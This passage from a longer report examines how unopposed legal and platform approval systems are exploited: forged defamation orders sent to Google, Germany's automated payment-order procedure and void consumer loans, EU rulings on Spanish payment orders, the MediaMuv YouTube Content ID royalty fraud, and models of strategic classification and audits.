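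Texas sued Solvera in August 2017, seeking up to $20,000 per violation and an order requiring the company to tell courts and search engines about any false judgments. The owner of the review site PissedConsumer.com had already sued lawyers it accused of using "stooge defendants" (ABA Journal, *Suit claims lawyers used 'stooge defendants'*). It had to withdraw that suit from federal court because the claims rested on state law, and it added Solvera when it refiled in 2017.

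Forging an order outright is easier to prosecute, since the court can say that it never issued the document. One forger pleaded guilty, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *What seems like a court's 'judgement entry'* mentions another man's conviction for contempt of court. Forgeries continued anyway. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nevada Lawyer Accused of Complicity in Forging a Court Order* covers a later accusation, and someone sent Google an order purportedly from the UK Supreme Court. The businessman it would have helped denied sending it. He said he had hired a company to clear his name and offered it £6,000 if it succeeded.

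Others used copyright complaints instead of court orders. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) found that somebody had copied one of its articles onto a fake website and told Google that the original was the copy. Somebody also sent Google a copyright notice against Volokh's study, but Google did not act on it.

### Which checks would have worked, and who would pay

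A notary's stamp is the obvious proof of identity, and a court can check the notary against the state's online register in minutes. This check would have caught the Colorado stamp but not Solvera's defendants, whose signatures, according to Texas, were always notarized in California. The location was a clue, since they claimed to live in the Houston area. But a notary confirms only who signed, not who wrote the review.

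A hearing requires the defendant to appear. The first judge to receive the "Robert Castle" case, in Shasta County, noticed a purported signature but no proof that anyone had served him, and ordered both sides to come in. The docket records no hearing. A similar case with the same plaintiff and defendant then appeared in Los Angeles County, where the court issued the injunction. One careful judge therefore only moved the case, and a filer can keep trying until a court doesn't ask for proof of service. Philadelphia's courts, which had received four of the 25 suspicious cases, began to watch for "phantom" defendants, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Philadelphia courts 'on lookout for filings against "phantom" defendants'*. To stop the refiling, other courts would have had to watch too, or at least search for earlier cases between the same parties.

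The most useful thing to check is whether the defendant wrote the page, which the website can often confirm. An author who has agreed to a judgment could log in to the account in front of a lawyer, or answer a message that the site sends to the address on file. This adds very little work for an honest plaintiff, because a defendant who consents is willing to help. The check would not work for posts made without an account, and someone who had planted a comment on the page would pass it, so the order should cover only the text that the defendant has proved to be theirs. Sending the same message in every case would also have reached authors like Chan before the judgment.

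Proving who wrote a post costs far more when the defendant does not cooperate. A plaintiff may need one subpoena to get the author's internet address from the website and another to get the user's name from the internet provider, which can take months and tens of thousands of dollars. After the frauds came to light, Google put this burden on everybody. Smith, in *Google thaws (a little) on defamation cases*, reported that Google had almost stopped acting on libel orders and then resumed inconsistently, sometimes asking for proof of service and authorship. One company had spent two years and several hundred thousand dollars on an order that Google declined. In another case, the defendant had admitted writing the posts and both sides' lawyers offered more information, but Google refused and restored links it had already removed. Smith works in reputation management and heard these stories from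 plaintiffs' lawyers, though he points out that his firm earns more when Google refuses. He considered it worst that Google would not say what proof it wanted.

There were few enough orders to check them more carefully. Volokh's 700 to 900 orders arrived over less than five years, or 12 to 16 a month. One employee could have spent a full day on each, looking up the notary, phoning the defendant and writing to the author through the website.

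Google can do this only while it remains free to refuse removal orders. In a 2017 brief to the California Supreme Court in *Hassell v. Bird*, Google said that it typically does not know how a plaintiff obtained an order, and that some of the defendants were fictitious. The case concerned an injunction ordering Yelp to remove reviews even though Yelp was not a party to the lawsuit. The court ruled against such injunctions. Volokh agreed with the result because platforms are the first line of defense against these frauds, and he criticized a proposal in Congress to remove their legal protection if they did not act on a court's finding. Without that protection, the judge would be the only check on a lawsuit against an invented defendant.

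## Automated payment orders in Germany and the European Union

A judge signed the orders against invented defendants. In Germany, a mostly automated procedure called the *Mahnverfahren* lets a creditor turn an unpaid bill into an enforceable order without a judge ever seeing the claim. The procedure can go wrong even when nobody forges a signature or hides a letter. In the 1980s, for example, some debtors knew they had signed a loan contract and fallen behind on payments, but didn't know the contract was void.

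### From form to enforcement order

The creditor fills in a form with the names, the sum and a short description of the claim. The procedure is for claims to which the creditor expects no objection, according to *Hinweise zum Vordruck für den Antrag auf Erlass eines Mahnbescheids*, Justiz NRW's official notes to the paper form. The court then sends the debtor an order to pay. It does not first check whether the claim is correct, according to *Widerspruch gegen einen Mahnbescheid einlegen*, the municipality of Sexau's guide for residents.

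According to FIM-Portal's *Mahn- und Vollstreckungsbescheid*, an official description of the service, the debtor has two weeks from delivery of the payment order to pay or object. If the debtor objects, the creditor must argue the case in an ordinary court to continue. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor makes a second request and receives an enforcement order, which has the force of a default judgment. The debtor then has two more weeks to object, but the creditor can already start seizing wages or bank balances.

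### The check that Germany dropped

Until 1977 a court official checked whether the facts on the form, if true, would entitle the creditor to the money. This check could catch a claim that failed on the creditor's own account, but not invented facts. The reform bill sent to the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, aimed to let the courts use computers and to protect debtors better. Leipold, in *Wie läßt sich der Zivilprozeß beschleunigen?*, dates the reform to July 1, 1977, and ranks it as the most important of many changes to German civil procedure in those years.

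Parliament was uneasy about dropping the check and asked whether debtors now needed a new criminal offense to protect them. The federal government (Bundesregierung) answered in its *Bericht über die Frage der Notwendigkeit der Einführung eines neuen Straftatbestandes* (1980), which also describes what debtors received in return. The order must state that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money. It comes with an objection form, and the debtor does not have to give reasons, whereas a New Jersey homeowner has to contest a foreclosure "with specificity". Debtors also got more time to object, which had usually been one week and sometimes only 24 hours.

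Creditors could also no longer design the forms themselves, which many had done using bold type and legal jargon to push people into paying. Nor could they request the enforcement order in advance, which had led courts to issue some orders for debts that the debtor had paid in the meantime.

The state justice ministries collected reports of misuse for 1978 and 1979. In several big-city courts, creditors who regularly used the procedure were adding unfounded or inflated charges to their claims, such as lump sums for "collection costs", interest on interest, or late-payment interest starting on the invoice date. The federal government attributed this to uncertainty over whether courts could still question such charges, and said they must do so whenever the form itself gives reason for doubt. By the end of 1979, only a few courts still saw more of these charges than before the reform. Prosecutors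 had reported eight investigations and the government knew of no convictions, so it saw no need for a new offense.

The fact that there were only eight investigations is weak evidence that misuse was rare. Officials could notice a strange fee on the form, but a void loan with a plausible balance looks like any other debt. Some ministries opposed a new offense because they expected that proving what the creditor had known would be impossible. That difficulty may also explain why there were no convictions.

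Debtors did use the new objection form. After the reform, creditors dropped far more claims once the debtor had objected, in some places twice as many as before, while the number of trials did not rise. The government concluded that people were fending off unjustified claims. Some creditors will have given up on valid claims that were too small to be worth a trial, but this probably does not explain all of the increase.

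### How many orders, and how many objections

The state statistical office's report *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, 2024) counts about 337,000 applications for payment orders in Baden-Württemberg in 2023. All but 3,000 were electronic or had a barcode for scanning. Companies, lawyers and debt collectors sent 91% of the applications, and private individuals about 4%. The court in Stuttgart has handled about 30 million cases since it automated the procedure in October 1982. It has issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, on average 42 days after the application.

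These totals put an upper limit on the share of debtors who could have objected to the first order. At most a third of the cases ended without an enforcement order, and that third also includes cases where the debtor paid, the letter could not be delivered or the creditor abandoned the claim. The other two thirds may include debtors who disputed only part of the sum.

Bavaria's figures give a rough lower limit on the share of payment orders that debtors oppose. According to Verkündung Bayern, the state's online gazette, 26,689 of the court cases completed there in 2024, or 24%, had started as payment orders. If Bavaria has as many applications per resident as Baden-Württemberg, it has about 400,000 a year, and about 7% of them end up in court. This estimate is shaky because creditors apply where they are based and trials take place where the debtor lives. The share that debtors oppose is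 probably between 7% and a third. In 24% of the Bavarian cases that started as payment orders, the court had already issued an enforcement order, so the second chance to object matters to thousands of people a year.

### Loans that no judge saw

A German loan contract is void if its terms are immoral under section 138 of the Civil Code. Infodienst Schuldnerberatung's *Kredit und Restschuldversicherung* (2015), a paper for debt advisers, explains how the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, applies this rule to interest rates. The court generally sees a striking imbalance if the rate is at least double the market rate or at least 12 percentage points above it. For the contract to be void, the borrower must also have accepted the terms only because they were in a weaker position.

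Lenders did badly when judges applied this test. In a 1983 decision published by Haufe, a legal publisher, the Federal Court of Justice agreed with the lower court that an installment loan from March 1976 was void. The lower court had awarded the lender only DM 349.22 plus interest.

A lender could avoid the test by using the Mahnverfahren, because the form had no room for the contract, only for a standard description of the claim. *Die mißbräuchliche Titulierung von Ratenkreditschulden mit Hilfe des Mahnverfahrens* (Bamberg, 1987), a doctoral thesis on this misuse, draws on a study published by the federal justice ministry. More than a million consumer loans carried at least double the typical rate reported by the central bank. Most of them were probably void if the other conditions were met. The study estimated the borrowers' losses at over DM 3 billion, or roughly DM 3,000 per loan. Borrowers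 could no longer recover about a quarter of that sum, because a judgment or an enforcement order had become final.

Lenders obtained 87% of their enforceable titles on terminated installment loans through the Mahnverfahren. Big banks used it for 57% of the loans they terminated, savings banks and most other lenders for 63% to 65%, and the installment banks, which specialized in consumer credit, for 79%. The installment banks also had the worst reputation for immoral contracts, and Bamberg suspected that they were misusing the procedure.

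The figures are consistent with that suspicion but do not prove it. Installment banks lent to people with little money, who may have defaulted more often without disputing the debt. Showing deliberate misuse would require comparing how often the same bank used the procedure for its void loans and for its valid ones. The borrowers' losses did not depend on the banks' motives, though, because the computer issued the order either way.

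Borrowers stay silent for a different reason here than in the New York debt cases. Somebody billed for a sofa that never arrived knows the claim is wrong, but a borrower with a void loan remembers signing the contract and missing the payments. The claim therefore looks right, and the borrower sees no more reason to object than somebody with a valid loan.

### Reopening a final order

Courts disagreed about whether an order that nobody had examined should be as final as a judgment. The appeal court in Düsseldorf had no reservations about treating the two alike, according to Bamberg, while the appeal court in Karlsruhe left the question open.

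In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice left the orders final but let some borrowers block their enforcement under Section 826 of the Civil Code, which makes a person liable for intentionally harming another in an immoral way. The order had to be wrong, the lender had to know this, and special circumstances had to make it immoral to rely on the order. The lender's choice of procedure counted as such a circumstance if the lender could have recognized, from the case law at the time, that a judge examining the claim would have rejected it.

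This removed some of the benefit of avoiding a judge, but it had two weaknesses. A lender that had applied for an order before the courts settled their test for interest rates could say it had no way of knowing its rate would fail. And the borrower, who had already failed to return a simple form, had to bring a lawsuit.

Later judges kept the remedy narrow. *Rechtskraft von Vollstreckungsbescheiden*, a 2005 decision of the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), concerned a 77-year-old woman who had received offers and insincere promises of prizes from two mail-order companies. The claims against her rested on acknowledgments of debt obtained by exploiting her inexperience. The court held that section 826 did not bar enforcement, even though the orders were wrong.

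### Keeping expensive loans out

The other remedy applies before an order is issued. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Verbraucherkredite, zur Änderung der Zivilprozeßordnung und anderer Gesetze* (1989) proposed excluding credit claims from the Mahnverfahren if the effective annual rate was above a ceiling. The rule is now in section 688 of the Code of Civil Procedure. According to the European Judicial Network's *Europäischer Zahlungsbefehl*, it excludes consumer credit whose rate is more than 12 percentage points above the base rate, a reference rate that follows the central bank's. The lender can still sue, but then a judge has to consider whether the stated facts support the claim, even if the borrower never responds.

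The ceiling only loosely follows the test for immoral loans, because the ceiling is based on the base rate and the test on the market rate. Suppose the base rate is 2%, so that the ceiling is 14%. If the market rate for consumer loans is 8%, a loan becomes suspect at 16%, and the ceiling also excludes loans between 14% and 16% that are merely expensive. If the market rate is 5%, a loan becomes suspect at 10%, and lenders can still use the Mahnverfahren for suspect loans up to 14%.

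### The European Court of Justice

Spain had a similar procedure, which came before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, in *Banco Español de Crédito, SA v Joaquín Calderón Camino* (2012). The case concerned a €30,000 car loan taken out in 2007 at 8.89% annual interest, with 29% interest on late payments. After seven missed installments, the bank applied for a payment order for €29,381.95. The borrower had not objected, but a judge in Sabadell declared the 29% rate void as an unfair term and replaced it with 19%. The bank appealed, arguing that the judge could not do this unless the borrower objected.

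The Court of Justice decided that a 1993 EU directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts does not allow a national law to restrict the judge in this way. It saw a significant risk that consumers would not object, because they had only 20 days, needed a lawyer for any claim above €900, might not know their rights, and learned little from the application about how the creditor had calculated the sum. A business could therefore deprive customers of the directive's protection simply by choosing the payment order over an ordinary lawsuit. American judges tend to see raising a defense for an absent party as taking sides, but the European court requires judges to do it because it regards the consumer as the weaker party.

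The judge in Sabadell was nevertheless wrong to substitute 19%. A court must strike out an unfair term without rewriting it, because otherwise businesses would have little to lose by including one. If 19% is the highest fair rate and judges only reduce unfair rates to that level, a lender that writes 29% into its contracts never earns less than one that writes 19%. If judges instead strike out the term and the lender gets no late-payment interest, writing 29% earns less on average once judges catch more than about a third of the cases.

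The ruling covers only judges who already have the legal and factual information they need to assess the term. This limit matters because Spanish law did not oblige the creditor to state the late-payment rate clearly, and a court that receives only a sum and a label cannot assess the term.

### What Spain changed

While that case was pending, Spain took unopposed payment orders away from judges to speed them up. From May 2010 a court registrar closed these cases and could check the formalities and the amount, but not whether the contract terms were fair.

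The Court of Justice's *Finanmadrid EFC* (2016) is an example of the result. A lender sought €13,447.01 from a borrower and three guarantors over another car loan, with late-payment interest of 1.5% a month and a €30 penalty for each missed installment. None of the four responded, and the registrar closed the case in June 2012. A judge in Cartagena first learned of it a year later, when the lender asked to enforce the decision. Spanish law at the time treated the matter as settled. The judge invited both sides to comment on the contract terms, but only the lender replied.

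The Court of Justice held that a judge must be able to examine the contract terms on the court's own initiative, either before the order is issued or when the creditor seeks to enforce it. A country may let a registrar issue the order, but a judge must then be able to make this check at enforcement, even if national law treats the registrar's decision as final.

According to *Consumers rights strike back*, an article on the legal blog Conflict of Laws, the 2012 ruling led to a reform that expressly allowed Spanish judges to assess the terms of consumer contracts on their own initiative in payment order cases. Since October 2015, the registrar has had to pass every claim based on a consumer contract to a judge before the order goes out. The court decided *Finanmadrid* after this change, but the case dealt with the old rules.

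The EU also has a payment order for cross-border debts, which a creditor can use instead of a national procedure. On the standard form, the creditor states the sum, the interest and the reason for the claim. A court in Vigo believed it could also ask the creditor for the contract terms, and in the *Bondora* cases of 2019 the Court of Justice agreed. Disputes over courts' checks on contract terms have continued, including in the Court of Justice's *Investcapital* (2024), which concerned a revolving credit agreement.

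Neither Spanish ruling decided anything about Germany, though the German government submitted observations in both cases. The German procedure still seems hard to reconcile with *Finanmadrid*, because the court that issues the order has no contract to examine, and a borrower who wants to use section 826 to stop a final order has to sue.

### Barring a category or checking each claim

The German procedure works very well for collecting debts that nobody disputes. A plumber with an unpaid invoice can get an enforceable order in six weeks without a lawyer. If a judge spent ten minutes on each of Baden-Württemberg's 337,000 applications, that would take about 56,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 35 judges. The check would add little in the plumber's case, because the customer already knows whether the repair worked. It is most justified when a claim has a legal defect that the debtor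 cannot be expected to notice.

However, the savings are not guaranteed. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, Bavaria's audit office, found that staffing there was well above its 2004 level even though applications had fallen and a larger share of them were fully electronic.

Excluding a category of claims takes almost no work per claim. A program can compare a rate with a ceiling, and the result does not depend on whether the borrower responds or how busy the judge is. Lenders also know the rule in advance. Before the ceiling, a lender with a void loan could fill in the form truthfully and still get its order. Now a lender whose loan is above the ceiling has to misstate the rate or disguise the debt as something else to get one. A borrower or prosecutor can later compare the form with the contract, which is much easier than proving the lender knew its loan was immoral.

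But the exclusion depends on what the creditor declares. The form asks for the date of the credit contract and its effective annual rate, and the computer has no contract to check them against. An AI triage system that saw only the filer's entries would have the same weakness. The 1989 bill tried to make the rate stated in the contract reliable through two penalties, which help only if somebody reads the contract. A lender that left the rate out could charge only the low statutory rate, and one that understated it would lose the difference.

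The ceiling also does not catch unfair terms unrelated to the annual rate. The Spanish car loan at 8.89% would have passed easily, although its late-payment rate was more than three times as high. Lenders can also change what they charge for. According to Infodienst Schuldnerberatung, plainly immoral interest rates disappeared soon after the courts had settled their test, and the industry looked for new sources of profit. The paper is about the insurance that lenders sell with loans. If the premium does not count toward the declared rate, a lender can lower the interest, charge more for the insurance and stay under the ceiling.

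Checking each contract would catch both the late-payment rate and much of the overpriced insurance, but the creditor would have to submit the contract and somebody would have to read it. This may take less work than the number of claims suggests, because lenders use the same printed terms for thousands of customers. Once a judge has ruled on a standard contract, a program could find the same wording in later applications, and judges would need to read only contracts with new terms.

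## Music royalties on YouTube: claims nobody disputed

When someone claims the royalties on a song on YouTube, the notice goes to whoever uploaded the video, and the song's real owner may never hear of it. The German court computer at least sends its order to the alleged debtor.

YouTube launched *Content ID*, the system that handles these claims, in 2007. A record label, film studio or other approved rightsholder supplies a copy of the work, called a *reference file*, and states which rights it owns and in which countries. Software makes a fingerprint of the file and compares it with the videos people upload. When it finds a match, it places a *claim* on the video and applies the policy the rightsholder chose in advance, which is to block the video, track its views, or leave it up and collect the advertising money. Rightsholders take the money in more than 90% of claims.

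Nobody checks whether a claimant owns the song. YouTube states in its copyright transparency report that it cannot determine this because it is not a court. Instead, it mainly protects against bad claims by limiting who may file. Applicants must show that people often repost their material and that they can manage an automated system. Smaller owners go through service providers, which register works for them. These limits matter because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once registered footage that included NASA's public-domain pictures of a Mars rover, and Content ID then claimed videos on other channels that used them, including NASA's own.

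### Two and a half billion claims a year

In 2025, the year covered by YouTube's latest transparency report, 7,626 rightsholders had access to Content ID and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Those 4,454 made 2,502,941,368 claims, an average of about 560,000 each. The total was 14% higher than the year before. Software makes almost all claims, and YouTube put the automatic share at over 99% in the second half of 2023. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes.

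An objection on YouTube goes first to the claimant, whereas in court it would bring in a judge. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it, and if the claimant doesn't answer, the claim lapses. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or file a legal request to remove the video. A removal puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. The uploader can reply with a *counter notification*, and the video then goes back up unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has gone to court.

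Few people go that far, as YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 show.

| Step | Number | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Uploader disputes the claim | 4,180,335 | 0.41% |
| Claimant reinstates it | 1,405,147 | 33.6% |
| Uploader appeals | 84,665 | 6.0% |
| All appeals, including 94,343 that skipped the dispute | 179,008 | |
| Claimant responds by requesting removal | 81,833 | 45.7% |
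| YouTube removes the video | 13,486 | 16.5% |
| Uploader sends a counter notification | 2,996 | 22.2% |

When claimants requested removal, five out of six uploaders cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Claimants back down too. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached the stage where the claimant had to sue, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit.

### How MediaMuv got in

Webster Batista Fernandez and Jose Teran used this system to collect about $23 million for music they did not own. By Batista's own account in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plea Agreement* (2022), he noticed in 2016 that many recordings on the internet were earning no royalties. He uploaded some to YouTube, said they were his, and began to receive payments. In early 2017 he and Teran set up a company, MediaMuv, to do the same on a large scale.

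On February 13, 2017, Batista emailed YouTube under another person's name. He said that MediaMuv owned more than 50,000 songs and asked for access to the content management system, where rightsholders register their works. MediaMuv got a contract with YouTube and, that April, another with a rights administrator that the court papers call A.R. The catalogue probably did not exist yet. Batista admitted that uploads of other people's music through the system began after he got access, and prosecutors say the pair hired people to build up the 50,000 titles.

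Some press accounts describe the access differently. TorrentFreak's *'Lead' YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* reported that MediaMuv was not a direct member of Content ID and worked through a trusted third party. Most of the money did come through A.R., which paid the pair at least $20.8 million, but the plea agreement is the better source on access and describes direct use of YouTube's system as well. YouTube and A.R. both accepted MediaMuv as a rightsholder.

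The contract with A.R. required little more than assurances. According to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021), which summarizes the indictment, MediaMuv described itself as the "writer, author, publisher, copyright holder and creator" of its library and promised not to deliver anything it suspected was not cleared for commercial use. In July 2017, to keep the scheme going, the pair forged three contracts with companies that supposedly managed certain artists and emailed them to A.R. and YouTube. This suggests that somebody had asked for proof, and the proof again came from the filer. Other emails came from employees who did not exist.

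At its height the operation had five to eight people searching YouTube for Latin music that was not earning royalties. They used a browser tool, downloaded each song they found, and added an invented record label such as "J & C Records". Batista and Teran then uploaded the songs as MediaMuv's and paid the searchers a share of the royalties.

### Why the owners did not object

MediaMuv chose songs that nobody else was collecting royalties on. If a label had already registered a song, the two claims would have conflicted, and YouTube has procedures for such conflicts. Searchers could use the lack of monetization to find songs where a rival claimant was unlikely, much as forgers could use the British list of estates without known heirs.

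Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues uploaded excerpts from 4,000 copyrighted recordings to YouTube as private videos for *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (2026), a preliminary draft. Content ID placed no claim on 1,814 of them, or 45%. It claimed about nine in ten recordings from the major labels but fewer than six in ten from independent ones, and it claimed obscure independent recordings least often. Some owners may have chosen not to use Content ID, and the software probably missed a few matches, but many of the unclaimed recordings would have been open to a false claim.

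The notice also reaches people who can't tell that the claim is false. Someone who uses a favorite song in a holiday video knows that the song belongs to someone else, so a claim looks right whoever makes it. Musicians can recognize a false claim on a song they uploaded themselves, but they get no notice when their song appears only in other people's videos. Creator Handbook's *YouTuber gets five years in prison for stealing $23 million* adds that victims often had no access to YouTube's rights-management platform, where they might have seen MediaMuv's claims.

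The sums were usually small. The $23,464,450 total averages about $470 per song over more than four years, so many owners would not have noticed the loss. But the indictment lists three artists, by their initials, who should have received between $102,000 and $133,000 each. According to TechSpot's *Man who stole more than $23 million*, the pair earned over $100,000 from "Me Llamas" by the Colombian group Piso 21, a video with more than 700 million views. Nobody had claimed the royalties even on this hit, perhaps because a song can have several owners. Creator Handbook describes this kind of fraud as common where there are several owners or no publisher.

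Some people objected publicly, but no YouTube rule required anyone to act on their complaints. A 2017 complaint about MediaMuv on Google's support forums drew more than 150 replies, and some musicians said the company was claiming their own uploads. Starting in January 2018, a Twitter account accused Batista and Teran of theft, posting 342 tweets over nearly four years, the newspaper New Times Broward-Palm Beach reported.

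Objections sent to MediaMuv went to the fraudsters themselves. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2023) quotes Teran's reply to a complaint made on behalf of someone identified as D.H. Teran refused to share any revenue, said MediaMuv had contracts, and offered to continue the discussion "in front of a federal judge". A real owner facing a bad claim might have written much the same reply. Most musicians would think it absurd to go to federal court over a few hundred dollars, so the threat worked whether or not Teran meant it.

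### Five years, and what came back

Law enforcement officers interviewed Teran in October 2019, but YouTube was still paying royalties when a grand jury indicted the two men in November 2021. On November 30, twelve days after Teran received his summons, $285,344 reached an account he controlled. He opened an account at another bank the same day and moved $191,450 into it. He first appeared in court the next day, and YouTube then withheld further payments. The fraud had lasted about five years, starting with Batista's first uploads in 2016.

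Both men pleaded guilty. In June 2023 Judge Douglas Rayes sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023). In August Batista received 46 months and three years of supervision, according to Radio X's *Second YouTube Fraudster Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* (2023). Batista's sentence was shorter although press coverage described him as the leader. He had pleaded guilty about nine months before Teran, under an agreement that capped his sentence at the bottom of the guideline range, and prosecutors held Teran's behavior after the indictment against him.

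The restitution gives a rare measure of how many victims stay silent. Shortly before Teran's sentencing, the court's probation office put the amount owed to victims at $1.46 million. Prosecutors asked for more time because most victims lived outside the United States, and they began publishing notices in Spanish. Hundreds of artists then came forward, and the court ordered the two men to pay $3.3 million, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. That is 14% of what they took. Some owners may have known but been unable to prove their rights, and others may have decided the paperwork was not worth it. Still, most of the money had no claimants even after two guilty pleas, wide press coverage and a public appeal, so it is not surprising that few owners objected before there was any publicity.

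### Reading a dispute rate of half a percent

The obvious reading of the 0.51% is that nearly all claims are right, and most surely are. In the test by Arnórsson and colleagues, Content ID identified the right work for 98% of the recordings it claimed. An uploader who has used a hit song without permission has no grounds to dispute the claim.

Other YouTube figures suggest that the dispute rate also depends on what the uploader stands to lose. In the second half of 2023, uploaders sent counter notifications against 7.5% of the removals requested through YouTube's public web form, which anybody can use. The rate was 1.5% for the version of the form reserved for experienced, approved claimants. Both forms remove the video, so much of that gap is probably due to approved claimants being more careful. But uploaders disputed only 0.41% of Content ID claims, which also come from approved claimants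 but usually take only the uploader's advertising money. Uploaders objected to approved claimants' removal requests nearly four times as often, even though a counter notification is harder to file than a dispute because it requires an address and may lead to a lawsuit. The restricted form and Content ID may catch different kinds of videos, which could explain part of the difference.

For most uploaders a dispute isn't worth the trouble. YouTube had paid rightsholders over $9 billion in advertising money from Content ID by the end of 2022 and over $12 billion by the end of 2024. That is roughly $3 billion in two years, while claimants made around 4.2 billion claims, so the average claim brought in about 70 cents. A small number of popular videos must account for much of the money, so the typical claim brought in less.

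Uploaders with more at stake may be afraid to object. Pixel Envy's *YouTube's Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes a paper from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argues that creators who depend on YouTube will give up income to avoid risking their accounts. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* says that a claim usually doesn't affect an uploader's channel. That is true of the claim itself, and an initial dispute rarely does harm, but an uploader who keeps objecting can get a strike. The 94% of uploaders who did not appeal a reinstated claim include some who realized they were wrong and some who were unwilling to take the risk, but the figures don't show how many there are of each.

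### What the outcomes of disputes can prove

Uploaders win two-thirds of disputes, but this doesn't mean that two-thirds of all claims are wrong, because disputed claims are not a random sample. People mostly dispute claims they believe are wrong, so wrong claims should be far more common among disputed claims than among the rest. Uploaders who have valuable videos, know something about copyright or like to argue are probably also overrepresented among those who dispute.

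Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes over the 2025 claims, so at least roughly 0.35% of all claims were wrong. The full share of wrong claims is 0.35% divided by the fraction of them that uploaders successfully dispute. If uploaders successfully dispute half of the wrong claims, 0.7% of all claims are wrong. If they successfully dispute one in ten, it is 3.5%, and if they successfully dispute one in a hundred, it is 35%. The published figures are consistent with all three. In the one-in-ten case, disputes would reduce the share of wrong claims only from 3.5% to 3.1%, so the lack of a dispute would be almost as weak a sign that a claim is right as it was for the debt claims in the earlier illustration when few people contested them.

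Even the minimum depends on how YouTube defines a successful dispute, which is one where the claimant releases the claim or lets the 30 days pass. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 successful disputes, in which claimants had released eight claims and let the other 21 expire. Here the claimant loses by default, and that silence is also ambiguous, because a label may have a valid claim and not bother to defend it over a few cents. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* doubts that a 30-day wait should count as a decision in the uploader's favor, though it accepts that the releases show claimants do not automatically reject every dispute. Failed disputes are no better as evidence of valid claims, since a fraudster can reinstate a claim as easily as an owner can.

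A better test uses works whose copyright status is known beforehand, so the result doesn't depend on anyone objecting. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 790 recordings of classical pieces that were out of copyright. The recordings were under open licenses that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID, but the system placed claims on 359 of them, or 45%. It usually identified the piece correctly but attributed the performance to a different recording. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, made 81 of the 417 claims, more than twice as many as any other. Some of its claims gave the wrong composer, in one case listing a work by Haydn as Bartók's. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with false assertions of copyright, though a badly kept catalogue could produce the same errors.

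The 45% shows that wrong claims can be very common in one kind of music while the overall dispute rate stays at half a percent. It does not apply to YouTube as a whole. Many musicians have recorded the same classical pieces, which makes one performance easy to confuse with another, and most videos with music do not use such pieces.

A single fraudulent claimant would barely change that rate. If a claimant of average size made 560,000 claims in 2025, all false, and uploaders disputed one in twenty, the overall rate would rise from 0.513% to 0.514%. Counting disputes separately for each claimant would reveal far more, and YouTube tells rightsholders that it monitors these counts. They would work best against a claimant who falsely claims songs by musicians who upload their own work, and much less well against one who claims songs that appear only in fans' videos, because the fans have no reason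 to object.

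## Theory: when gaming pays and when audits stop it

MediaMuv, the New York process servers and the forgers of English wills all weighed what it took to make a case look undisputed against what an approved case would bring in. Computer scientists and economists have modeled this choice, and their models show when a stricter rule is enough to keep false entries out, when only checking works, and how much checking is needed.

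### Buying books to get into school

*Strategic classification* is the study of classifiers whose subjects change what they present to get a better label. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads it and may then change what Jury sees, at a cost both players know. Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything, so it picks the rule with Contestant's response in mind.

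Their example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books at home should help predict how well an applicant will do. Once parents know that schools consider this number, they can buy books that nobody reads.

Suppose the children who will do well at a school are those whose homes already have at least 100 books, a book costs $5, and a place at the school is worth $500 to any family. A family will then buy up to 100 books to get in. If the school requires 100 books, every family can qualify. If it requires 200, only families that started with at least 100 will buy enough to qualify. The school then admits exactly the right children, even though it doesn't know how many books each family had at first.

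Hardt and colleagues prove that for a broad class of gaming costs, the best rule is always a threshold that the decider raises to allow for gaming. They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier with even a little gaming, although their estimate of the spammers' costs was only roughly right.

The class of costs is less natural than it sounds. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it requires moving between any two states to be free in at least one direction. That is reasonable for books, which anyone can throw away, but not when a person can trade one feature for another. Hardt and colleagues show that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

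The school also had to know the $5 and the $500. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a decider that knows neither people's true features nor their costs, which differ from person to person. The decider improves its rule over many rounds by watching how people respond. A court with a fast lane would find this harder, because it seldom learns which approved cases were false.

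### What honest people pay for a stricter rule

The school with the 200-book rule made no mistakes, but many deserving families had to buy books to get in. If their collections range evenly from 100 to 300 books, half the families have to buy some, at an average cost of $250. The average across all deserving families is $125, spent on books that nobody learns from.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this average the *social burden*. They prove that any rule that does better against gaming than the rule that ignores gaming also imposes a higher social burden. As the threshold rises, accuracy improves to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. A decider that cares about both should usually set the threshold below the one that maximizes accuracy.

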